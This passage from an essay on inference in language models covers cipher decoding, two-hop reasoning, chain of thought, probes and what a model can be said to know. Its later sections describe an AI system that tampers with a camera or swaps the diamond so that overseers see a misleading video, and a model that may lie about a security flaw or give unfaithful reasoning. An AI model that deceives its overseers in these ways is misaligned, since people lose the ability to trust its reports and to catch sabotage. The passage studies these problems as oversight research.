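McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 correctly decoded messages with a shift of 13 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The likelihood of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded messages using the same shift, it succeeded 21% of the time on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

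Individual mistakes show the same pull. With a shift of 8, GPT-4 decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent", which looks like a proverb but has nothing to do with the message.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how McCoy and colleagues derived this effect from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a coded word is either "hovel" or "house", and imperfect decoding favours "hovel", the correct answer, by four to one. If "house" is ten times as common in text, Bayes' theorem favours it by ten to four, a probability of 0.71. Someone who can decode only roughly can reasonably choose the common word. But a shift cipher leaves no real doubt about the message, so anyone who decoded it fully would ignore how common the words are.

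The pull toward likely answers is therefore a sign that the decoding is incomplete. Either too little training or too few layers would leave it incomplete, so we can't tell from the pull which was the cause.

### Learned inference in people

When people combine a prior with new evidence, they underweight the prior in some studies, which is called base-rate neglect, and underweight the evidence in others, which is called conservatism. A theory that people always underweight the same one can't explain both findings.

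*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the brain has a recognition model, much like an encoder, that maps a question directly to a probability distribution. Experience adjusts the model so that its output is, on average, as close as possible to the correct posterior. Because its capacity is limited, the model becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones.

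The fever example from the first section, where 80% of infected patients and 10% of other patients run a fever, shows how this could produce both errors. Suppose a doctor has always worked where one patient in ten has the infection. The doctor has never needed to consider the infection rate, and has learned that a fever means a 0.47 probability of infection. In a new clinic where half the patients have the infection, the correct probability is 0.89, but the doctor neglects the base rate and still answers 0.47 by reflex.

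Suppose a second doctor has worked in places with very different infection rates but has seen only patients with a fever. This doctor has learned to judge by the rate alone. Where the rate is one in ten, a patient without a fever has only about a 0.02 probability of infection, but this doctor's reflex gives 0.47. This time the doctor neglects the evidence, but both doctors ignore whatever didn't vary in their past cases.

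Dasgupta and colleagues tested this idea by changing which questions people met in an experiment, and could control whether people underreacted to the prior or to the evidence. This supports learned inference better than the existence of either bias does, because each bias has other possible explanations. For example, *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes an experiment in which people estimated which of two boxes a series of coloured beads came from, and suggests that base-rate neglect may result from a noisy representation of earlier beliefs. Such noise doesn't by itself explain why changing the earlier questions would change which information people neglect.

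Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, argues that reusing earlier computations saves effort but leads to errors when a new question is unlike past ones. The evidence is about people, so we can't infer from it what happens inside a transformer. But it shows that a limited recognition model can produce opposite errors depending on its past inputs, so the direction of an error "toward the typical case" depends on which cases were in training.

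### Facts that never appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that reasoning helps, even though it adds no new data, because training texts are local. Each text covers a few closely related things. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France discuss the climate of Paris.

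A numerical example of this uses three variables, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time, and $C$ matches $B$ 90% of the time. The training data includes $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. If $A$ is 1, what is the probability that $C$ is 1?

Reasoning through $B$ gives

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

A network that has to answer directly has never had to learn this number. If it falls back on how often $C$ is 1 overall, it gives 0.5. The average loss from using 0.5 where the correct probability is 0.82 is

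$$0.82 \ln\frac{0.82}{0.5} + 0.18 \ln\frac{0.18}{0.5} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the average value of $G_{\text{truth}}$, the gain in log probability on the correct answer. $G_{\text{self}}$, which takes the KL divergence in the other direction, is 0.26 nats. The reasoned probability is exactly right in this example, which avoids a problem we had with real language models.

The gap depends on how reliable the links are. With perfect links it would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a chain of any length. With links that are 90% reliable, it falls from 0.22 nats for two links to about 0.05 for five, because $A$ then reveals little about the last variable, so the overall frequency is nearly the right answer.

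Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this result for chains of any length. Their loss function includes a term that pulls the network's probabilities toward a uniform distribution. The best possible network then gives slightly weakened probabilities for neighbouring variables, and uniform ones for pairs that never appeared together. Chaining the weakened links gives a biased estimate, but a better one than the direct answer. If the network has learned 0.8 for each link instead of 0.9, for instance, reasoning gives 0.68, which is closer to the true value of 0.82 than the direct answer of 0.5 is. The proof places no limit on the network's size or depth, so more layers wouldn't close this gap.

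However, the uniform answer comes from the extra term in the loss. Without that term, the training data would not determine the network's answer about $A$ and $C$, and a network might happen to generalize correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The experiment with local training data

Prystawski and colleagues built ten random networks of cause and effect, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. They favoured strong dependencies, since otherwise each variable's overall frequency would have predicted it well enough. For each network they trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples, each listing the values of a few variables close together in the network. They also chose 25 strongly related pairs of variables per network and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same sample.

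They then asked the model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. The model either answered directly or first generated values for other variables. In one condition they specified which variables to generate, and in another the model selected them. They averaged the answers over ten samples of the intermediate values.

The model estimated probabilities significantly more accurately when it generated intermediate variables than when it answered directly, and it did almost as well when it chose the variables itself. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra passes alone.

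Two control conditions tested whether locality was the reason. When each sample contained almost all the variables, reasoning gave no substantial advantage, even though the 25 pairs still never appeared together. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, reasoning couldn't work well because the model hadn't learned reliable steps to chain.

For strongly related pairs that did appear together in local training, the direct answers were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. So the same ten layers could give accurate direct answers about relationships that training had covered.

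The fallback to overall frequencies was less complete than in the theorem, and it was strongest when the samples grouped unrelated variables. With proper local samples, the direct answers were only somewhat closer to the overall frequencies than the reasoned ones were (mean squared distances of about 0.115 and 0.134). Prystawski and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain why transformers fall back on these frequencies.

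### Two-hop questions

Two-hop questions pose the same problem in ordinary language. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, and then recall that he was married to Yoko Ono.

Famous examples make poor tests because a training text may mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training.

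Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written reasoning. They kept the other 243 for testing. Each name was a single token for Llama, so its immediate answers took strictly one pass.

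All the models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. Their immediate answers to the test questions were no better than chance. But Llama beat chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when two facts share a document, training links Russ to Showing directly. In the $A$–$B$–$C$ example, this would be like showing $A$ with $C$.

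Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order across its layers. A pass has to find the first fact before it can look up the second, so the first fact has to be in an earlier layer. If training placed facts in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. They then forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed when it had to answer immediately.

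However, Llama could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% of these questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it recalled. It answered roughly 20% correctly, which is well above chance and more than memorized answers can explain. Single passes can therefore join facts from separate texts, but not reliably.

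Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested newer and larger models on real facts. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model only about chains whose individual facts it knew. With reasoning turned off, three large open-weight models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. On questions with four or more hops, none got more than 12% right. The researchers removed chains in which the database directly linked non-neighbouring items, but such items may still have appeared together in training texts. The figures may therefore overstate how well the models join facts.

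The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. The prompt used invented names and included sixteen other chains as distractions. So these models can perform two dependent steps in a single pass, at least when they don't have to retrieve the facts from memory.

Failures on longer chains look more like the result of too few layers. With the facts in the prompt, the Kimi model correctly answered 99% of three-hop questions, but only 81%, 58% and 29% of questions with four, five and six hops. From memory, too, accuracy fell faster than it would if each join succeeded independently. If each join succeeded 64% of the time, a model would correctly answer 26% of four-hop questions, which have three joins. That is more than double the best score. But the training data probably contains few six-hop questions, which could also explain part of the decline.

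Smaller models can fail even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained from scratch, tested this with prompts that contained a link and a birth year. Most models scored near 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing among what were effectively three equally likely answers. Only transformers with eight billion parameters did better, reaching about 50% after training on a trillion tokens. Even this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Several changes to the architecture did not make two-hop answers reliable either.

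### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain one cause of the failure in small transformers. They trained eight-layer networks from scratch on artificial facts of the form "item, relation, item". The networks learned every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions during training.

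After long training, the networks answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. They also improved if only the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. Accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the layers divide the work. The lower layers found the bridge item correctly, but the upper layers didn't then look up the second fact, because training on single facts had never required them to. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just pass it to the output. The network had therefore stored the second fact where it couldn't use it to answer a two-hop question.

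Training the upper layers to look up these facts from internal representations substantially improved the answers, even though this training included no two-hop questions. Depth had not been the limit, since the number of layers stayed the same. Another remedy was to give the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The upper layers could then use everything the lower ones had learned, and the networks generalized to every kind of two-hop question in the test.

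This second result complicates the choice between training and architecture. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so a fact in one layer isn't automatically available in another. Either better training or a different architecture of the same depth can work around that. Balesni and colleagues suggested that their much larger models failed for a similar reason: a representation of Hay that works as an answer may not work as the start of a new lookup.

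### Asking the same question again

Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question immediately gives the correct option a probability of 0.3. A majority vote over eleven sampled answers is then correct about 8% of the time, which is worse than a single draw. If the probability were 0.7, the vote would be correct 92% of the time. More samples only give us a better estimate of which answer the network already gives the higher probability.

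Resampling helps reasoned answers more, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. In the $A$–$B$–$C$ example, a single trace samples one value of $B$ and then gives $C$ a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The average loss is 0.64 nats, hardly better than the direct answer's 0.69 nats. Averaging over many traces gives $C$ a probability of 0.82 and lowers the loss to 0.47 nats, so most of the gain in this example comes from combining several lines of reasoning. In the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues, the error of the reasoned estimates was also high with few samples and fell quickly with more.

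Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the traces share. If the network has learned 0.8 for each link, the average approaches 0.68 instead of 0.82, and a loss of 0.05 nats remains no matter how many traces we draw.

Similar questions should share errors too. The clipped encoder from earlier outputs a mean of 1 at both $x = 5$ and $x = 6$, so changing the input slightly doesn't help. Language models also tend to fail on whole types of question. GPT-4 failed on almost every sentence for 22 of the 25 ciphers, and *Physics of Language Models* found that changing the wording, answer format or subject did not fix two-hop answers. Filler tokens do help some models, but they also allow the network to do more computation. A shortage of layers would also make errors persist across samples and wordings, so this evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

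### Answers that a small change reverses

Suppose the correct output is −1 when $x$ is negative and 1 when it is positive, and an encoder's output can rise by at most 2 for each unit of $x$. The best such encoder rises steadily from −1 at $x = -0.5$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$, so it fails close to the point where the correct output changes. At $x = 0.1$ it outputs 0.2, a squared error of 0.64, while at $x = 1$ it has no error.

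This is the least secure of the five predictions, because the definition of amortization doesn't require a network to be smooth. In one example from McCoy and colleagues that fits the prediction, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29. However, 30 appears much more often in text than 29, so a bias toward likely answers would explain this mistake equally well.

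Other results count against the prediction. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked whether two points were exactly a given number of steps apart. Removing a single connection can reverse the answer at both one step and three, but the models were right 93% to 100% of the time at one step and 49% to 56% of the time at three, which is close to chance. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than how sensitive the answer is to a single connection. Changing one digit of a nine-digit number can also change many digits of a product, but GPT-2 Small learned to multiply such numbers without written steps.

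### Where training and depth predict different results

According to the amortization account in the table below, the network's layers could produce the right output for this kind of question, but training has not made them do so. According to the depth account, the question needs more sequential steps than one pass can perform.

| Case | Amortization account | Depth account | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
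| Common and rare versions of a task with the same steps | rare version worse | both equal | yes |
| Direction of wrong answers | toward the typical answer | no direction unless the computation is left incomplete | only partly |
| Many samples of an immediate answer | same error | same error | no |
| Two facts from separate texts, with enough layers | often missed | found | yes |
| Two facts that appeared together in training | found | found | no |
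| Longer chains of facts | worse if rare in training | worse once the layers run out | no |
| A small change reverses the answer, but few steps are needed | missed if the network is too smooth | found | yes |
| Many unavoidable steps, with extensive training | can improve | still missed | yes |

The amortization account fits the results on rare ciphers and on the two-hop networks of Zhang and colleagues better than the depth account does. The depth account may be right about long chains, where the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two. The case in the last row would be decisive, but it needs a problem with no shortcut, and the multiplication results show how easily we can think a slow method is necessary when it isn't.

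Both accounts can also be true of the same model. A pass might miss a two-hop question because training stored the second fact in the wrong place, and a twenty-hop question because it runs out of layers.

### When reasoning adds nothing or does harm

Reasoning doesn't help on every kind of problem, which suggests that immediate answers fall short only on some. Balesni and colleagues cite Sprague and others (2024), who found that a chain of thought mainly benefits mathematical and symbolic problems. Kurtulush's results fit this finding, with large gains on mathematics and hardly any on general multiple-choice questions.

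The amortization account can explain small gains from reasoning on common kinds of question, since training has already brought the immediate answer close to the reasoned one. The experiment by Prystawski and colleagues is a clear case, because direct answers were nearly perfect for pairs that had appeared together. If the account is right, we should also expect large gains on non-mathematical factual questions that join separate topics. The two-hop results show such gains, which general knowledge tests may miss because most of their questions require only one fact.

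The concentration in mathematics fits the depth account at least as well, since mathematical problems often have many dependent steps. But we can't use it to choose between the accounts, because those steps can also be combined in so many ways that most combinations never occur in training.

Cases where reasoning makes answers worse are harder to reconcile with the comparison to encoders, because an amortization gap can never be negative. Reasoning made one of Kurtulush's models worse at programming, and in *Reasoning on a Spectrum* quick answers beat a chain of thought on commonsense questions.

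A variation on the $A$–$B$–$C$ example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training did show $A$ with $C$, that they match 90% of the time, and that the model's direct answer is 0.9, which is correct. If the model instead writes down a value for $B$ and answers from $B$ alone, and each link is 80% reliable, the reasoned answer is 0.68 because the written steps replace a strong direct connection with two weaker ones. The loss from reasoning is about 0.14 nats.

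## Does a model know a conclusion that it reaches only by reasoning?

In variational inference, the generative model and the encoder are separate components, so one can be right where the other is wrong. At $x = 6$, the generative model's prior and noise determine a posterior mean of 3, even if nobody calculates it, but the clipped encoder outputs 1.

A language model uses the same weights for both roles. We can still separate its immediate answers from its reasoned ones, since they come from two ways of running the network. But while a joint distribution $p(x, z)$ allows only one posterior for each $x$, the weights of a language model aren't guaranteed to imply a single answer. In the $A$–$B$–$C$ example, they give $C$ a probability of 0.5 when the model answers directly and 0.82 when it reasons through $B$. Nothing in the weights marks 0.82 as the model's real answer. We prefer it because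 we know it is correct, and in the variation where training had shown $A$ with $C$, the direct answer was better.

### Three views of what a model knows

On the single-pass view, a model knows only what it can answer immediately. This fits how people talk about arithmetic. Most people asked for 17 × 23 would say that they don't know but can work it out. Knowledge in this sense is ready for use, which matters if the model has to act without time to reason.

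A single pass isn't a natural unit for measuring what a model knows. Filler dots greatly improved DeepSeek V3's immediate answers, but it would be odd to say that the dots taught it anything. People sometimes need a few seconds to remember a name, and we still say that they know it. The single-pass view also sets a time limit, which is zero written tokens.

On the budget view, a model knows what it would conclude within a stated amount of reasoning. This is closer to everyday usage, in which someone can know an answer that takes a little effort to reach, and to what users care about, which is what they can get from a model with a given amount of computation.

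One objection is that any particular reasoning budget is arbitrary. When Carlon and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its accuracy rose gradually with the number of tokens allowed, with no jump that could mark a boundary between knowing and not knowing. A very large budget would also count discoveries as things the model already knew. If a model proved an open conjecture after a month of computation, we'd have to say that it had known the theorem all along.

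We can answer the first part of the objection by including the budget in the claim. The budget in "knows within 512 tokens" is arbitrary, but so is the time limit in "can run five kilometres in 25 minutes", which still describes a real ability. The claim also needs a success rate, since different traces can end in different answers. The second part of the objection shows that the word "know" stops being useful at some large budget, but it doesn't show where. That seems tolerable to us, though it means that "the model knows this" is an incomplete claim on its own.

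On the implication view, a model knows everything its weights imply. A chain of thought written without tools adds no outside information, so whatever the model concludes must already follow from the question and the weights. This view doesn't require a limit on computation, and it is the closest of the three views to the variational posterior.

It runs into an old problem in the logic of knowledge, called logical omniscience. The standard logic treats someone as knowing a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with their information. Write $Kp$ for "the person knows that $p$". Then

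$$Kp \;\text{ and }\; K(p \rightarrow q) \quad\text{together give}\quad Kq,$$

and the person also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all situations. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would therefore know every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved. They would also know the prime factors of any 600-digit number, since the factors follow from the rules of multiplication. Much of modern encryption relies on the fact that nobody can find such factors in practice.

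We wouldn't say that the doctor with thirty possible diseases knows the posterior over a billion combinations of them, even though saying so could be defended as an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. Variational inference uses the posterior in roughly that way, as a standard for measuring approximations.

Language models raise a further problem because they learn from texts that contradict one another. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. If we treated everything a model accepts as a premise, its weights would imply everything, and we would learn nothing from the view about that model in particular. We could restrict the premises and the permitted inferences, but those restrictions would be as arbitrary as a budget.

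### Usable information

Shannon's information theory has a similar problem, because mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another for someone with unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code.

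Their alternative starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that a limited observer can use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input (written $\varnothing$), and gives a probability distribution over $y$. The smallest average loss that any rule in the family can achieve is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[x](y)\right],$$

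and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity without the input. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

A technical condition lets the observer ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule.

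Suppose $x$ consists of two random bits, and $y$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An observer with unlimited computation can predict $y$ perfectly, so the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose the observer can only take a weighted sum of the two bits and convert it into a probability. The best such rule gives 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero. If someone first works out whether the bits differ and adds the result to the input, the same limited observer can use all 0.69 nats.

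Processing the input can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this mainly with decryption. A chain of thought has a similar effect in a language model, because each written step turns the question into a form that makes the answer easier to predict in the next pass.

If the family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function that an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights, the definition uses the best of them, even if training did not find it. To describe one trained model, we can instead use a family that contains only that model's answers and all constant guesses. In the $A$–$B$–$C$ example, $A$ then contains no usable information about $C$ when the model answers immediately, and 0.22 nats when it reasons first. The increase is the average $G_{\text{truth}}$ that we found earlier.

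*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, which can be negative when a model would do better to ignore the input. In the yes-or-no example, reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9. If half of all such questions have the answer yes, a guess without seeing the question has probability 0.5 of being correct. The pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information is then $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or −0.92 nats, for the immediate answer and $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59 nats, for the reasoned one.

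Usable information therefore gives the budget view a unit of measurement. We still have to choose the budget, and we can't use the measure to determine whether a model has done a particular computation on a particular occasion.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers often want to find out what a model has worked out but doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, and a trained predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record after each one. People then select the sequences whose videos look good. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. If the predictor got the video right by keeping track of the tampering, it seems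 to know something that the people would want to know.

The proposal is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal computation. People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's model of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters most. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that produces the direct translator even in the worst case, and find a counterexample to each simpler method they examine.

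"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires that a solution not give an answer when the model unambiguously knows that another one is better. It doesn't formally define "knows", but lists signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact, without claiming that any of them is necessary. One sign is that some feature of the computation the model actually carried out is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model achieve a low loss.

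Still, a conclusion that the model could have drawn but didn't would fail this test. The report also discusses encrypted text whose original message may follow from what the model has observed but would take far too much computation to work out. The direct translator could fail in such a case, as could the human simulator. The model and its reporter together also have to run in about the same time as the original model, which rules out long extra inference. So the problem concerns what a model has computed, and a solution wouldn't have to extract everything the weights imply.

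In an appendix, the predictor is a variational autoencoder. One network predicts the hidden state $z$ from the earlier video and the planned actions, an encoder infers $z$ with the later video as additional input, and a third network predicts the later video from $z$. In training, the reporter answers from a sample of $z$ drawn from the encoder's output, so the encoder's amortization gap directly affects the reporter's answers. Suppose a faint tear in the later video reveals that a robber has put a fake screen in front of the camera. The correct posterior probability of tampering is 0.9, but the encoder gives 0.05 because its training data included few such tears. A perfect direct translator would then honestly report a 5% chance of tampering, which is far too low.

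A predictor that misses the tampering altogether will often predict the wrong video too, so the plan won't look attractive. In the report's main test case, the predictor reasons with an explicit network of causes and effects, so it can't predict that tampering will produce a good-looking video without representing the tampering. But a trained network might learn that a certain series of commands is followed by a steady picture without ever computing why, just as a model that has seen $A$ with $C$ doesn't need $B$. The predicted video would then be correct, the diamond would be gone, and the reporter would have nothing to translate. Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic predictors may use simple heuristics and correlations of this kind. Further reasoning by the model might then reveal the theft, but a reporter that only translates what the predictor has already computed would not.

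### What a probe can find

Researchers usually do this kind of work with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict whether a statement is true, the model represents something related to the statement's truth.

A probe can only find what the pass computed. In the small two-hop networks of the previous section, the lower layers retrieved the bridge item, but the upper layers never retrieved the second fact. We'd expect a probe for the bridge item to succeed and a probe for the final answer to fail. That failure would show that this pass didn't reach the answer, but not whether the model could reach it by writing out its reasoning.

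The opposite mistake is to attribute the probe's computation to the network. If the activations contain the two random bits from the earlier example, a linear probe can't predict whether they differ, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it does the computation itself. A large enough probe could even work out the answer from the text of the question, without the model, so counting its success as the model's knowledge would return us to the implication view.

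Linear probes reduce this risk, at the cost of missing information that the network stores in a more complicated form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this cost using the definition of Xu and colleagues: a representation can contain a lot of information about a variable, very little of which is usable by a linear predictor. So a negative result from a linear probe might mean either that the network didn't compute the answer or that the probe couldn't decode it. (Sparse autoencoders add another possible source of error, because their encoders can miss features that the activations contain.)

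### Recoverable answers

Wang and Zhu (2026) state in the subtitle of *The Detection–Extraction Gap* that models "know the answer before they can say it". They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond), and programming problems (HumanEval).

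For each problem, they let the model write a complete chain of thought, cut it off at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and tested each partial chain in two ways. In the forced test, they added words announcing the final answer, and the model had to complete the sentence. In the free test, the model continued from the same point eight times without being told to stop. They counted an answer as recoverable if enough of the eight continuations ended correctly, which meant at least six for the models in thinking mode.

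With the larger Qwen model in thinking mode, 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable after a tenth of the chain, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct. For gpt-oss-120b, 92.4% of the free continuations and 22.0% of the forced answers were correct at the same point. When asked to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the larger Qwen model gave −50 in all eight free continuations but 50 as its forced answer.

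(The abstract puts the failure rate of forced answers at 42% of recoverable cases, which looks like a slip. The study counts 208 failures for the larger Qwen model. That is 42% of all 500 problems, but about 59% of the 350 or so that were recoverable.)

This shows that the model already knew the answer only if we accept the budget view. The model could reason for as long as it needed in the free continuations, so in many of them it may have worked out the answer after the cut. Wang and Zhu's control supports this reading. On MATH-500, eight attempts from scratch scored only 1.4 percentage points below eight continuations from the 10% point. If success in a free continuation shows that the model already knew the answer, then it also "knew" most of the answers before it had written a word. On GPQA Diamond, complete attempts from scratch scored 14 to 20 points below a method that stopped early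 and used the continuations, so the partial chains seem to have contributed something there.

At one point the study describes its measure of when an answer becomes recoverable as "a behavioral recoverability metric, not a claim about internal states". That description is accurate, but it is weaker than the subtitle's claim. The study's main theoretical result doesn't support the stronger claim either, because it holds for any two distributions, whatever caused them to differ. It proves that the accuracy of free and forced answers can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

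Most of the pattern looks like an ordinary inference gap, because the difference between the two tests fell below five points once the model had written 70% of the chain. But missing computation can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also depended on how Wang and Zhu worded the forced answer. It was 39 to 45 points with wordings that used the standard mathematical answer box and 56 to 94 points with others. The wording should have little effect on how much of the problem the model has solved, so some of the loss probably comes from the request being unfamiliar.

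Some of the results also pose a problem for the budget view, which seems to assume that more reasoning never removes knowledge. In thinking mode, the smaller Qwen model got 29 problems right when Wang and Zhu stopped it early but wrong with its full chain. They found that in these cases the full chain had first reached the correct answer and then replaced it. On this view, the model knew those answers within the shorter budget but not within the longer one. We could define the budget as a maximum and let the model stop at any point within it, but then someone has to decide when it should have stopped.

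### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't produce

Questions that need only one stored fact give a clearer view of the output because they require little reasoning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models store more facts than they express. They tested three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

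One definition measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how it ranks answers. Each answer gets a score, and the model's knowledge score is the share of all pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly has a knowledge score of 0.83. This avoids judging a model by a single answer, which can change with the wording of the question or the sampling method.

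The scores in this definition can come from different sources. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question together with a candidate answer. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

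In all three models, the internal scores measured more knowledge than the external ones. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The study also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it in any of the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so these answers must have been very unlikely outputs.

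A fair objection to the result about 1,000 samples is that the probe has an unfair advantage, because recognizing the right answer is easier than recalling it. In the variational example, the generative model would also score a mean of 3 above a mean of 1 at $x = 6$, although the encoder never outputs 3. A correct answer that the model recognizes but never generates could be the same kind of failure, in which case inference is part of the cause.

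The objection has less force against the 40% difference, because the model, like the probe, is given the proposed answer when it judges whether that answer is true. The probe still ranked answers better, so the activations evidently contained a signal that the model's own judgment didn't fully use. This shortfall is in the output, and more inference wouldn't obviously fix it. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the model received no comparable training in judging answers, so some of the difference may come from the probe's extra training.

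The single-pass view is ambiguous because a fact can be available in the activations of a pass without being available in its output.

### Mistakes and lies

Suppose a model writes a program, and a developer then asks it whether the program contains a security flaw. The model immediately answers no. When allowed to reason, it finds that one function passes unchecked input to another, so it answers yes. The developer may suspect that the first answer was a lie.

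The contradiction alone is weak evidence that the model lied. A lie requires the model to have worked out the truth and output something else, and finding this flaw means connecting two distant parts of a file, which a single pass may well fail to do. If the model makes similar mistakes on questions where it has nothing to gain, or if filler tokens correct the answer, an inference error is the better explanation. The suspicion of lying is stronger if the model misses flaws only when reporting them would count against it, and finds equally difficult ones in other people's programs.

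If a probe detected the flaw during the pass in which the model answered no, that would strengthen the case that the model lied, since the pass would have computed the truth. It wouldn't prove a lie, though, because the models that Gekhman and colleagues studied also had better information in their activations than in their outputs, and they had no obvious reason to conceal facts such as who released a record. A failed probe wouldn't rule out a lie either, because the information might be present in a form that the probe can't decode.

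The reasoned answer may not be the sincere one either. Wang and Zhu cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning didn't faithfully reflect how it reached its decision, so either answer could be the misleading one.

Immediate answers are a poor basis for safety tests for a related reason. Wang and Zhu warn that tests that force an answer may underestimate what a model has already computed. Their experiment supports a slightly different warning, equally important in practice, that such tests can miss what the model would work out with a few hundred more tokens. An evaluator who concludes from immediate answers that a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous has tested it only without any tokens for reasoning.
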